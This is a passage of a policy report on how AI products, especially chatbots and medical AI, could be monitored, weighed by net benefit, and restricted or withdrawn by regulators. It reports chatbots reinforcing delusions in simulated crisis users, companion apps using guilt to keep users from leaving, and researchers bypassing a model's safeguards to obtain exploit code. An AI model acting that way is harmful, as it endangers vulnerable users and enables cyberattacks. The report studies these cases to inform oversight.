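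Health records are another possible source of evidence. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched records at a large American medical centre to estimate how common psychotic symptoms linked to chatbots are. They note that earlier evidence consisted mainly of case reports, opinion pieces and simulations, plus one analysis from Denmark. A records search finds a case only if a clinician asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer, so the estimate could rise just because more clinicians start asking. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, write that the real-life effect of chatbots on young people at risk of suicide "remains unknown". They found that nearly all tests used single messages written by researchers, although chatbots do much worse when a person reveals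 the risk indirectly or gradually.

Simulated conversations can get around part of this problem. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. Transluce gave every model the same set of simulated users, so differences in the replies came from the models and their settings. GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69–82% of the relevant conversations, and the newest models did so in about 2–36%. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. Transluce also had to test the older models through the developer interface because their makers had removed them from the consumer apps, which may have had other safeguards.

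Reviewers are therefore much more likely to prove that a chatbot reinforces delusions than to establish how many people it made ill. Proof of the behaviour should usually be enough to order a repair, because clinicians already have good reason to think that encouraging a delusion is dangerous. A permanent withdrawal requires some estimate of how much harm the behaviour does, and at present that estimate would be very uncertain.

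### Recalls of AI medical devices

Monitoring is more advanced for AI in health care, where each device has a known maker and a regulator that receives reports. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared with the agency's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. Wrong diagnoses or measurements led to 109 of the recalls, delays or loss of function to 44, physical hazards to 14 and biochemical hazards to 13.

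Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, partly because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. The risk still seems to fall with time in estimates by Lee and colleagues that allow for this. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

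Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. They also looked for earlier warning signs in the FDA's database of adverse events and in safety notices from 18 European countries. The most common problem, found in 12 of the recalled devices, was that people had used the device in a way the manufacturer didn't expect or had failed to use it. This supports assessing the system-in-use as well as the algorithm.

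The researchers found no report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though they may have missed some reports because they searched by device and manufacturer name. Public reports apparently gave no warning of about half of the recalls, even though manufacturers have a legal duty to report.

Neither study measures how often medical AI goes wrong. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 12% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2% of those that were software alone, so many of the recalls may have had nothing to do with AI. Lee and colleagues note that they excluded software updates not labelled as recalls, though a manufacturer can fix a bad algorithm with such an update. Price argues in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that poor performance for a particular group of patients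 doesn't fit the usual reporting system.

### When a working model seems to fail

Monitoring can also make a good product look bad. Many hospital models predict that a patient is about to get worse so that doctors can prevent it. If the doctors succeed, the patient does not get worse, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

Suppose a model assesses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will deteriorate without extra treatment. It flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat all 200 and prevent half of those 80 deteriorations.

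| | If nobody acts on the warnings | If treatment prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deteriorated | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged and stayed well | 120 | 160 |
| Not flagged and deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged and stayed well | 780 | 780 |
| Share of deteriorations that the model flagged | 80% | 67% |
| Share of warnings that came true | 40% | 20% |

The model is equally good in both columns, and in the second it has helped prevent 40 people from getting worse. Yet a reviewer with only the hospital's records would conclude that its warnings had become half as reliable. If the treatment always worked, none of the warnings would come true. A stop criterion based on these figures would therefore tend to remove the most useful models first.

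Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrate the effect with a simulation, first presented elsewhere, on a published hospital model. Although the model's real accuracy did not change, its apparent accuracy fell sharply as the simulated doctors acted on more warnings and their treatments worked better. In further simulations, when doctors became 16 percentage points more likely to treat, the apparent share of deteriorations that the model caught was off by about 40% of its true value, and the apparent share of correct warnings by about 65%.

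They propose estimating how many bad outcomes the model prevented and adding them back. In the table, the model flags 20% of patients and lowers the share of all patients who deteriorate from 10% to 6%. Dividing that 4-point drop by the 20% flagged gives 20 percentage points, and adding these raises the share of correct warnings from 20% to its true 40%. In their simulations, the method closely recovered the true figures. But a real hospital would first have to estimate how well the treatment works, and hidden differences between treated and untreated patients could distort that estimate without anyone being able to tell. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient.

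Hospitals could instead hide the model's output for a random sample of patients. This would be a fair test, but it becomes hard to defend once doctors rely on the warnings. An easier check is to watch the patients whom the model did not flag. In the table, 97.5% of them stayed well in both columns, because the model affects treatment only through its warnings. If that share falls, the model may really be missing more patients, although the patients may also have changed.

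Retraining a model that only appears to have decayed can make it worse. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated retraining models on records that the models' own warnings had altered. In one simulation, of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, correct warnings prevented the death only 5% of the time. Even so, after one round of retraining, the share of survivors whom the model correctly classed as low-risk fell from 44% to 27%. The retrained model had learned from the records of patients who looked dangerously ill but survived because of the old model's warnings.

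Some apparent decay is genuine. Vaid and colleagues mention a sepsis model that went out of service after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the data it received. Reviewers need to find out what people did with the warnings before they decide whether a model's decay is genuine. The same applies outside health care. For example, when a bank's fraud detector blocks a payment, the bank may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent.

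### Harms that monitoring misses

Some harms never produce an event that anyone would report. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the possible effects of chatbots, even when no single message is unsafe. If a product caused 20 million people to sleep half an hour less each night, the total harm could be large, but no doctor would file a report. Audits can find some of the causes. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, an audit of six companion apps found that five used tactics such as guilt to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye. But such an audit doesn't show how those tactics affect people over several years.

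Other harms take a long time to appear. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier outcome when the important one is slow, such as survival at five days for a model that predicts survival at 30 days. This works if the early outcome reliably precedes the late one. For a child who grows up with an AI companion, nobody yet knows which early sign would predict trouble with friendships at age 25. Surveys of loneliness may miss the problem, as *Optimising for Flourishing* points out, because a person can lose social skills without feeling lonely in the meantime. By the time researchers have an answer, the product will have changed many times.

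People harmed by a product they have never used are the hardest to find. A student whose classmates make a fake nude image of her has no account with the image generator, and its log may record only that the user was satisfied. A job applicant whom a screening tool wrongly ranks last usually doesn't know that the tool exists. The employer never sees how well she would have done the job, so it can't detect the mistake from its own data. Reviewers would have to look for such mistakes, for example by sending the tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age.

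## Weighing benefit against harm: keep, restrict or withdraw

Even with a reliable count of a product's harms, reviewers have to compare them with its benefits to judge whether people would be better off without it. The fourth premise of the argument for transfer is that there is an agreed rule for making this comparison. HTA bodies have such a rule, and it works well when benefits and harms can be measured in a single unit, but they seldom can be for a general-purpose chatbot.

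### Net benefit, worked through for a triage tool

The rule is to calculate a technology's net benefit, the value of its benefits minus its harms and costs:

net benefit = (health gained × value per unit of health) − cost

In England the unit of health is the QALY, and NICE's threshold values each one at £25,000 to £35,000. The health service has a fixed budget, so money spent on one treatment can't be spent on other patients. If £30,000 would buy one QALY elsewhere, a treatment that costs £30,000 has to produce at least one QALY to be worth funding.

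In its manual, NICE treats the threshold as a range and gives other considerations more weight as the cost rises within it. The range doesn't yet apply to most AI because NICE uses it for technology appraisals, which mainly concern medicines. NICE is waiting for the government to decide whether to extend it to other guidance, including guidance on digital products.

In this invented example, an AI triage tool asks patients about their symptoms and decides how urgently they need care. It handles 1 million consultations a year and saves £4 of staff time on each. In 20 of every 100,000 consultations, it makes a mistake that a nurse would have avoided, and the patient suffers serious harm equal to the loss of one QALY, valued here at £30,000.

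The tool therefore saves £4 million a year but causes 200 serious harms, valued at £6 million, so keeping it is £2 million a year worse than withdrawing it. The savings could buy about 133 QALYs for other patients, but its harms lose 200. Most technologies that NICE assesses improve health at extra cost, whereas this one saves money but worsens health. The manual applies the same range to both kinds.

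Now suppose 80% of the harm falls in 10% of the uses, such as consultations about chest pain. If the health service bars those uses, the tool still handles 900,000 consultations and saves £3.6 million. It causes 40 serious harms, valued at £1.2 million, so the net gain is £2.4 million a year.

Even if staff ignored the restriction in half of the barred consultations, restricting the tool would still be slightly better than withdrawing it. The case for restriction is weaker on savings. Hill and colleagues warn that productivity gains from health AI may not turn into savings, and that monitoring and governance have continuing costs. A nurse who gains two spare minutes between patients, for example, may not be able to do anything useful with them. The restricted tool needs to save at least £1.33 per consultation to break even, excluding the cost of monitoring.

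### What better evidence is worth

Reviewers would rarely know the harm rate this exactly. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 5 or 35 per 100,000, so the average is still 20.

| Serious harms per 100,000 consultations | Keep | Restrict | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +£2.5m | +£3.3m | £0 |
| 20 (the average) | −£2.0m | +£2.4m | £0 |
| 35 | −£6.5m | +£1.5m | £0 |

If reviewers must decide now and can only keep or withdraw the tool, they should withdraw it. If they could learn the true harm rate first, they would keep the tool at a rate of 5, gaining £2.5 million, and withdraw it at a rate of 35. The two rates are equally likely, so knowing the true one is worth £1.25 million a year on average. Economists call this the expected value of perfect information, and no study of the harm rate could be worth more.

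Real studies are worth less. A study with an 80% chance of identifying the right rate would be worth £350,000 a year. One with less than about a 72% chance would be worth nothing, because withdrawal would still be the better choice even after a reassuring result.

Once restriction is possible, perfect information about the harm rate is also worth nothing, because restriction is the best choice at both rates and at any other rate from about 2 to 60 per 100,000. NICE's manual calls a figure at which the decision changes a "switching value". The switching values here are so far apart that reviewers could be badly wrong about the rate and still make the right choice.

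But this depends on knowing which uses cause the harm. Suppose the average rate is known to be 20, but the harm is equally likely to be concentrated as described or spread evenly over all uses. If it is spread evenly, barring 10% of uses removes only 10% of the harm, and the restricted tool loses £1.8 million a year. Finding out which is true would be worth £900,000 a year.

### Using a technology while researchers study it

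If research is worth paying for, someone has to decide whether people may use the technology while it is done. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes "approval with research", where patients get the technology while studies continue, from "only in research", where only participants in a suitable study get it.

The choice depends partly on whether approval would prevent the study. Patients who can already get a treatment have little reason to join a trial that might give them something else. But rare side effects may show up only when many people use a product. Claxton and colleagues therefore accept that approval with research can be right even for a technology that looks like poor value, provided that the research is impossible without approval and worth more than the losses in the meantime. They also argue that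 even a free technology might deserve rejection or research-only use if its effects are uncertain enough. That argument seems equally relevant to a free chatbot.

Some costs cannot be recovered if a decision is reversed, such as a hospital's spending on equipment it later stops using. These irrecoverable costs are a reason to wait for evidence before adopting a technology, even one that looks like good value. They can also be a reason to keep a technology already in use for longer, because removing it has irrecoverable costs too.

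Suppose the triage tool cannot be restricted, and withdrawing it would cost a further £3 million for hiring and training nurses. Keeping it for one more year, during a study that reveals the true rate, would lose £2 million on average. If the rate turned out to be 5, the tool would gain £2.5 million in the second year. If it turned out to be 35, the health service would withdraw the tool and pay the £3 million then. Over two years, waiting would cost £2.25 million on average, less than the £3 million for immediate withdrawal.

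That calculation slightly favours waiting, but the tool would be expected to cause 200 serious harms during the extra year. Those harms can't be undone either, and the patients harmed could reasonably object that the health service kept the tool running partly to learn from what happened to them. At the least, the health service would have to tell patients about the suspected danger and let them choose a nurse instead.

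### The Cancer Drugs Fund

England uses a form of approval with research, called managed access, for medicines. If a medicine could plausibly be good value but the evidence is too uncertain, patients can have it for up to five years while the company and the health service collect data. Dedicated funds pay for the medicine at a temporary price. NICE then reassesses the medicine and can't give it a second period of managed access. If the company submits no evidence, NICE withdraws its guidance.

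The Cancer Drugs Fund has worked this way since 2016. An earlier version, which began in 2010, paid for drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet reviewed, and it went far over budget. *Scoping Review of International Experience of a Dedicated Fund* describes clear entry and exit criteria as part of the reform.

Most drugs that leave the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund are recommended for routine funding. *NICE Cancer Drug Fund Exits* (Vidisheva, van Hees and Thurgar, 2024) counted 33 treatments that had left by June 2024. NICE recommended 29 of them (88%), 13 of these for only some of the patients covered by the drug's licence. It did not recommend the other four, two of them because the company made no submission. *Bridging the Uncertainty* (Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa), which covers an overlapping period from February 2022 to March 2025, found that 23 of 24 reassessed drugs got a positive recommendation,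 five of them for a narrower use than before. The median time from entry to routine funding was more than three and a half years.

These results are less reassuring because preliminary results suggest that the extra evidence often left the original questions unanswered. Okediji, Austin and colleagues checked 12 randomly chosen cases in *Does participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund resolve uncertainty*. Of 30 uncertainties that NICE had named when the drugs entered the fund, the reassessment resolved 37%, partly resolved 17% and left 47% unresolved.

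The fund may choose its drugs well. Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa found that companies' estimates of health gains were much the same at exit as at entry, which suggests that the early predictions were sound, although the companies produced both sets. The success rate is also normal for NICE, which recommends 91% of all the treatments it evaluates. But a committee may also find it hard to reject a drug that patients have been receiving for three years. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, so the fund is poor evidence that conditional funding removes bad products. The fund does ensure that NICE will review each drug again. *Prevalence of Immature Survival Data for Anticancer Drugs* reports that, among other approvals based on early survival data, NICE had revisited only one when better data arrived.

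Managed access can also settle in advance what happens to existing patients. Under NICE's manual, a medicine that fails is no longer available to new patients. The agreement for elosulfase alfa, a drug for a rare inherited disease, was stricter. *Elosulfase alfa in the treatment of mucopolysaccharidosis type IVA* explains that if NICE rejected the drug after five years, funding would end for everyone, in a controlled way, and that patients learned this before they joined. A product withdrawn for harm would need the stricter terms, which cover existing users too.

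For health AI, NICE has a separate arrangement that lets hospitals use a promising product while researchers gather evidence, without obliging the health service to pay. Harmala, Unwin and colleagues reviewed 33 evaluations covering 236 digital products in *NICE evaluations of AI and digital technologies*. NICE handled 28 of the 33 through its process for products at an early stage of evidence, and 23 of the 27 completed evaluations recommended at least some of the products for conditional or routine use. The essential evidence most often missing was on whether the products worked. Healthcare Management's *NICE conditionally recommends AI tools that spot warning signs of bowel cancer* describes one conditional recommendation, for software that alerts doctors to possible growths during a bowel examination.

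Hill and colleagues recommend attaching explicit stop criteria to conditional recommendations for health AI that changes often. A stop criterion is a result, named in advance, that leads to restriction, suspension or withdrawal. For the unrestricted triage tool, an obvious choice would be 13 serious harms per 100,000 consultations, roughly where the harm begins to outweigh the savings.

### Products with no agreed unit of benefit

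A chatbot can help one person with homework, another with a tax form and a third with loneliness. QALYs capture little of this benefit. Reviewers could instead measure it in money, for instance by asking users how much they would pay to keep the product. But rich people can pay more than poor people for the same help, whereas QALYs count a year of healthy life equally for everyone. Someone who uses a chatbot compulsively may also be willing to pay a lot for a product that is harming them.

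Reviewers can avoid some of these problems by calculating a switching value, the benefit at which their decision would change. In the earlier illustration, a chatbot with 100 million users raised their suicide rate by 10%, causing about 900 extra deaths a year. If each death means the loss of 40 QALYs, valued at £30,000 each, the total loss is £1.08 billion a year, or about £11 per user. Reviewers then only have to judge whether the average user gains more than £11 a year from benefits such as homework help and company, without valuing them precisely. That seems likely, given that some users pay more than £11 every month.

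Critics could reply that this only moves the disagreement to the price of a QALY. That price is partly a political choice even in health care. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* sets out a power for ministers to direct NICE's core threshold, and the government has since raised the range from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to one that starts at £25,000. The unrestricted triage tool would break even at £20,000 per QALY but lose £1 million a year at £25,000, even though neither the tool nor its patients had changed.

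Still, an explicit price per QALY lets people see when their disagreement about the value of health affects the decision. Restriction is the best choice for the triage tool at any value from £2,500 to £90,000 per QALY, so people with very different views of what health is worth should agree on it. Where no option is best across such a wide range, as when the decision depends on the chatbot's value to a lonely person, reviewers will have to make the judgement themselves and defend it, though a calculation would help them explain it.

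### Non-users and rights

HTA already counts effects on some people who never use the technology, including patients who lose other care because money was spent on it and, in some cases, carers. In principle, reviewers could add the effects on everyone else to the same sum. If the restricted triage tool sent too many people to emergency departments, and other patients lost 80 QALYs a year because of longer queues, that loss would cancel out the tool's entire gain of £2.4 million.

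Non-users' losses shouldn't simply be added to users' gains and losses, because non-users never accepted the risk and get nothing in return. A man who plans his diet with an unreliable AI tool chooses to risk his own health, but a student whose classmates make a fake nude image of her has made no such choice. Still, societies do impose some risks on people who haven't agreed to them (pedestrians breathe exhaust fumes), and giving every non-user a veto would end most technologies. A reasonable compromise is to count non-users' losses in full and refuse to offset them with gains that users could get more safely. For example, an image generator can block nude images of real people and keep nearly all of its legitimate value.

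Some violations shouldn't be weighed against benefits. If the triage tool gave disabled patients a lower priority because of their disability, no saving on other patients would excuse it. If savings could offset discrimination, a cheap enough product could discriminate without limit. HTA bodies accept this for their own decisions. NICE's manual, for example, keeps its legal duties on equality and human rights separate from its assessment of how a technology affects health inequalities, so NICE must meet those duties even when a technology is cost-effective.

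Large services violate somebody's rights sooner or later. A hospital with a million patients will at some point disclose a record to the wrong person, and nobody thinks it should close for that. Withdrawing a product can also threaten rights, for example if a deaf patient relies on AI captions to speak to a doctor. Reviewers should therefore consider whether a violation is part of how the product works. If the product can't perform its function without violating rights, or the provider knows of a violation and leaves it in place, reviewers shouldn't ask how much the product saves. If violations are accidental and the provider corrects them and compensates the victims, reviewers can weigh their frequency along with the product's other harms and benefits.

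### Severe harm to a few, small gains to many

Many people would reject the £11 calculation for the chatbot even if they accepted every number in it. It implies that 900 deaths are acceptable if 100 million people each get slightly more than £11 worth of convenience. On one view, small benefits to different people can't be added together to outweigh a death, because no single person gains anything comparable to what each victim loses.

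But people accept trades of this kind for themselves. They drive to a better restaurant despite a tiny risk of death, and would think it odd if someone stopped them. If a product exposes everyone to the same small risk and gives everyone a benefit worth that risk, each user could reasonably accept the risk in advance, although a few will be harmed.

This defence fails when the risk is known to be unequal. In the triage example, a patient in the dangerous 10% of consultations has a 1 in 625 chance of serious harm, compared with 1 in 22,500 for everyone else. That patient's expected loss is £48, which no informed patient would accept to save the health service £4. In the chatbot illustration, if all the extra deaths occur among the million heaviest users, the loss is about £1,080 for each of them, so a net benefit to the average user is no defence.

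NICE allows for some of this. Its manual lets a committee exclude a subgroup from a recommendation even when a technology is good value for the whole population. NICE also multiplies the value of QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for medicines that treat the most severe conditions. That weighting reflects the severity of the illness a patient already has, but reviewers could weight the harms a technology causes in a similar way. With a weight of 1.7 on its harms, the unrestricted triage tool would lose £6.2 million a year, while the restricted one would still gain about £1.6 million.

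Restriction can be unfair too. If the 10% for whom the tool is dangerous are mostly patients who speak little English, barring them from it protects them but may make them wait longer than everyone else. NICE requires committees to consider the harms of excluding a subgroup as well as including it, and to respect equality law. The health service would then have to offer those patients a nurse within a similar time, and subtract the cost from the £2.4 million.

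### Low-probability catastrophe

Comparing expected benefit with expected harm stops being useful when a harm is enormous and nobody can estimate its probability. Consider a hypothetical general-purpose model that is worth £1 billion a year to its users and has some chance of helping a terrorist start an epidemic that kills 10 million people. At 40 QALYs per death and £30,000 per QALY, the loss would be £12 trillion, so the model would be worth keeping only if the annual chance was below 1 in 12,000. One expert might put the chance at 1 in 1,000, which gives an expected loss of £12 billion a year, and another at 1 in a million, which gives £12 million. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on which expert the reviewers believe.

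Supporters of the calculation would say that the decision has to be made whether or not anyone estimates the chance. Keeping the model on sale assumes that the risk is small enough, and the figure of 1 in 12,000 at least shows what the model's defenders have to believe. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't address a problem particular to reassessment. Reviewers of medicines learn from harms that have occurred and act to prevent more of them, whereas here reviewers need to prevent the first event.

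Claxton and colleagues' reasoning about irrecoverable costs supports caution about catastrophic risks, because it is possible to reverse a wrong decision to wait but not an epidemic. Net benefit is therefore the wrong test for these risks. Someone would have to set a limit, before release, on how dangerous a model's capabilities may be without proven safeguards. Reassessment could still help to enforce that limit if a failed safeguard test were a stop criterion, so that a model could be stopped before it injures anyone.

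### Who has to prove what

A company that wants NICE's recommendation has to provide the evidence, because committees don't recommend technologies with unproven benefits. Most AI products reach the public without any such test, so in practice critics have to prove harm using data that the provider holds.

Once there is a credible signal of harm, there is a good case for shifting part of the burden of proof to the provider. As with the German health apps, the provider is usually best placed to produce the evidence, and it has little reason to hurry if it loses nothing by delay. NICE's manual goes some way in this direction by allowing guidance to be withdrawn, permanently or temporarily, without proof of harm, when a technology is no longer considered safe or when its safety "becomes uncertain".

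There is also a strong case against requiring a provider to prove its product harmless whenever a signal appears. Signals are easy to produce, and a rival or a newspaper could start one. Few products would survive the requirement, because nobody can prove the absence of a rare harm. Even ruling out a 10% rise in suicides would take a study of tens of millions of people. Small companies would close because they couldn't run a study that large, though large companies might manage it.

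The triage example suggests that reviewers should weigh the expected losses from keeping a product against those from withdrawing it, rather than require proof of harm or proof of safety. In that example, withdrawing the tool is better than keeping it once the chance that the true rate is 35 exceeds 28%. Waiting until harm was more likely than not would therefore be too long, and a reviewer who waited for 90% certainty would by then be accepting an expected loss of £5.6 million a year. The 28% threshold depends on the relative losses from the two possible mistakes, and would be higher for a product with larger benefits or milder harms. NICE similarly tells committees in its manual to consider how likely a wrong decision is and what its consequences would be.

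Stronger steps should require more evidence. A credible signal of harm should be enough to oblige the provider to hand over its records and help with a study. If there is also a plausible mechanism and an identifiable group at risk, reviewers should be able to restrict the risky use for a limited time, and the provider should have to show why the restriction ought to end. Permanent withdrawal for everyone causes the greatest losses, including for people who depend on the product, so reviewers should have to show that it is better than the best available restriction.

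The provider shouldn't be able to prevent that by withholding the evidence. If it misses a reasonable deadline for data that only it has, reviewers should decide as if the missing data were unfavourable. A small company that has the data but can't afford to analyse them is in a different position, and could ask an independent laboratory to do the work.

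## Who has the power to restrict or remove an AI product

A reviewer can set a provider a deadline, but someone has to be able to act if the provider misses it. The fifth premise of the argument for transfer is that someone has this power. Most chatbots have no payer that could cut off their funding, so the premise depends on public purchasers, regulators and courts. Together they have plenty of power, but the fastest action so far rested on almost no published evidence, and the more careful procedures either take years or barely cover general-purpose chatbots.

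### Governments as purchasers

The closest equivalent to a payer is a government that buys AI for its own use. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It is mainly meant to speed up US federal agencies' adoption of AI, but it also requires them to stop using "high-impact" AI that lacks certain safeguards. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as who gets housing or a job.

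Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the safeguards. They must test the AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and keep it under human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also take feedback from the public and give anyone affected a human review and a chance to appeal. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function but can keep the rest of the system.

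The impact assessment resembles a small HTA. The agency has to compare the expected benefit with its existing process, set out the costs and possible harms, and schedule reassessments, including after any significant modification. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the tool reviews the assessment. An official also signs to accept the risk, which makes one person responsible in a way that NICE's old review dates did not.

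The arrangement is weaker at stopping the use of a tool. The agency that wants the tool also judges whether it complies. Vought requires a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what that level is. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if it would increase overall risk or hinder critical operations, and must recertify each waiver every year. Small pilots are exempt, and the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. It also creates no rights for the public, so someone wrongly turned down by a non-compliant tool can't use the memorandum to make the agency switch the tool off.

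By the April deadline, agencies only had to have their documents ready for the budget office, and did not have to report publicly which tools they had stopped using. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver, or state that they have none, but the rule on discontinuing a tool requires no similar notice, so outsiders can count waivers more easily than discontinued tools.

### What the EU AI Act allows

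For products that people buy themselves, regulators matter more than purchasers. The EU AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, and recall as any measure to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. The provider of a hosted chatbot could do either from its own servers. It could withdraw the chatbot without recalling it by closing it to new customers and letting existing ones continue, much as Dutch policymakers let patients finish a treatment.

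Under Article 79, a national authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether it complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The company normally gets a chance to respond before the order. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or remove the system in its own country, and must notify the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must also restrict or remove the system.

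Authorities can start this procedure when they suspect a risk, but they can issue the order only if the system breaches the Act. For high-risk systems, Article 82 also lets them act against a system that is dangerous even though it complies with the Act. A companion chatbot usually isn't high-risk under the Act, so an authority would have to show that it broke one of the few rules that apply more widely, such as the ban on exploiting people's age or disability in ways that cause significant harm. The Act also refers to general product safety law as a safety net, though it is less clear how well that law fits a chatbot that runs on a remote server.

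The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. The Commission can request mitigation measures only where there is a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, but it can request withdrawal wherever that is "necessary and appropriate".

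The Act's timetable still limits these powers. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so there is little enforcement practice to judge. Amendments made in 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A national authority can't base an Article 79 order on a breach of those duties until they apply.

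### Medical device and data protection powers

American device law sets a clearer standard of evidence. The FDA can order a company to stop distributing a device immediately if there is a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. The company is entitled to a hearing within ten days, and the agency can then order a recall. In practice the FDA usually starts with a milder step, such as a warning letter. It sent one in February 2025 to Exer Labs, whose software uses AI to analyse how people move, because the company was marketing the software for diagnosis without clearance. A warning letter isn't an order, but a company that ignores one risks being taken to court. The FDA's power also depends on what a product is for, so it usually doesn't cover a companion app that makes no medical claims, even if many of the app's users are ill.

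Data protection authorities can act against almost any chatbot, because a chatbot has to process what people type. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect. It objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to opt out of training and an age check. The authority did not have to show that ChatGPT had hurt anyone, which makes the power quick to use but also limits it, since a chatbot could handle personal data properly and still encourage delusions.

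### An export order that reached everyone

The most drastic use of public power over an AI product so far relied on a law written mainly for goods. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to do so.

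The order was based on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit.

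An HTA body would recognise Anthropic's argument, since it compares the product with the available alternatives. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing one model prevents little harm. The best reply is that the government was worried about the next bypass as well as this one, and Mythos-level abilities lay behind the same safeguards. The public can't easily judge between these two arguments. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department under secretary, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and had not needed a review by other departments. But the letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern.

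Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented, since it covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, without explaining which of those uses the models made possible.

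It is also doubtful that answering a prompt counts as an export. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as one, but someone who uses Fable over the internet never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The government could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument a stretch, since the same rules don't treat ordinary compiled software as released to a foreigner just because an expert could laboriously reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible, but notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

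The order was difficult to challenge because the U.S. Code exempts export control functions from the usual public comment requirements and from the ordinary provisions on judicial review. The challenge that reached a court came from Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its platform on Fable. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order. The company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute.

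A week later the question became much less urgent. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

The order in effect suspended the model for 19 days. When the possible harm is very large, a short suspension on uncertain evidence can be reasonable, and this one led to a repair. But the government published neither a test the model had failed nor one it had to pass, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether the new filter was necessary or sufficient. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe models, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

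The order has since affected other companies. Later in June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). This restricted the models without banning them, and it worked because OpenAI only had to admit a short list of customers, whereas Anthropic would have had to sort through millions of existing ones.

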